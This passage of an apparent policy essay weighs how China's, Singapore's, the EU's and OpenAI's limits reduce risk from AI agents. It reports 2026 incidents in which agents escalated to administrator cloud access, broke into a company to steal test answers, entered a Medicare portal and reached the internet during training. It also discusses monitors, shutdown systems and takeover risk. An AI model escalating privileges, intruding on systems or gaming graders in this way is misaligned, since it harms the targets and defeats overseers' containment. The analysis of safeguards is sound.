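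The Chinese experts are right that limits help. The Lisbon agent can't spend more than its card allows, regardless of its goals. Hugging Face also stopped the intrusion with fairly conventional security work.

But the experts assume that an agent has only the permissions people gave it. OpenAI's agents started with very few permissions and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent that can take over the system that enforces a quota may be able to change the quota. The experts also gave the view Geopolitechs reports before these incidents became public, and some may have changed their minds since.

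The incidents support Christiano's diagnosis better than his forecast. Breaking into a company to steal the answers to a test is a striking example of gaming a grader. But the agents broke in to get the answers, and there's no sign that they tried to gain lasting power or stop people from shutting them down. A takeover would require agents to evade many independent defences for a long time, while in 2026 one maintainer and one security team were enough to stop the worst attempts. But capabilities could improve a lot in three years at the current rate of progress, and AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

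Much of the risk therefore depends on whether the limits improve faster than agents' ability to get around them. A spending cap set at a bank, where the agent can't reach it, is much stronger than one in the agent's own harness. A shutdown system is useful only if someone notices the problem and decides to use it, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June.

### Which part of the risk each limit reduces

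China's Implementation Opinions, which three government bodies issued in May 2026, call for dividing decisions into three classes: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent does on its own and to overrule it. On the Lisbon trip, a company might let only the user choose who attends, require authorisation for payments, and let the agent search for fares on its own. Dividing decisions this way mainly reduces *u*, because a person has to agree before the agent takes the more serious steps, but only if that person reads the request.

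The document also sets stricter rules for sensitive sectors, where regulators decide which uses to permit and can require registration, testing and recalls. Recalls reduce *N* for a faulty agent, and testing may reduce *p*. But Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document also promotes agents in 19 kinds of setting, so *N* will rise overall if the policy succeeds.

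Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to restrict an agent's access and autonomy in advance, which reduces *s*, and to choose points where a person must approve the agent's actions, which reduces *u*. It is guidance, so its effect depends on how many companies follow it. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls Singapore's approach bottom-up and China's top-down.

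The EU AI Act works less directly. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). Restricting sales reduces *N*, and the threat of a fine gives developers a reason to reduce the other terms. The Act also requires providers to report serious safety issues. Fortune (2026) notes that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. Reporting an incident comes too late to stop it but can help others prevent similar ones.

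OpenAI has imposed the most specific limits, though only on itself. In August, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards that correspond closely to the model. Alignment training reduces *p*, monitoring reduces *u*, and limits on what agents can reach reduce *s*. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

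These rules didn't prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds stricter rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

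| Limit | Terms it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| China's three classes of decision | *u* | People may approve without reading |
| China's rules for sensitive sectors | *N* and *p* | The same policy promotes wider use |
| Singapore's framework | *u* and *s* | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | *N* directly, the others through fines and reports | Slow compared with an agent |
| OpenAI's pauses | *N*, temporarily | Training resumes |
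| OpenAI's containment and monitoring rules | *u* and *s* | The company can change them |

Most of these government measures concern agents that people use, but the year's intrusions came from agents in training and testing. China's three classes depend on having a user to ask, and no user was watching when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, developers and evaluators mostly set their own rules for the settings where the worst intrusions began. AISI (2026) has concluded that its own test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
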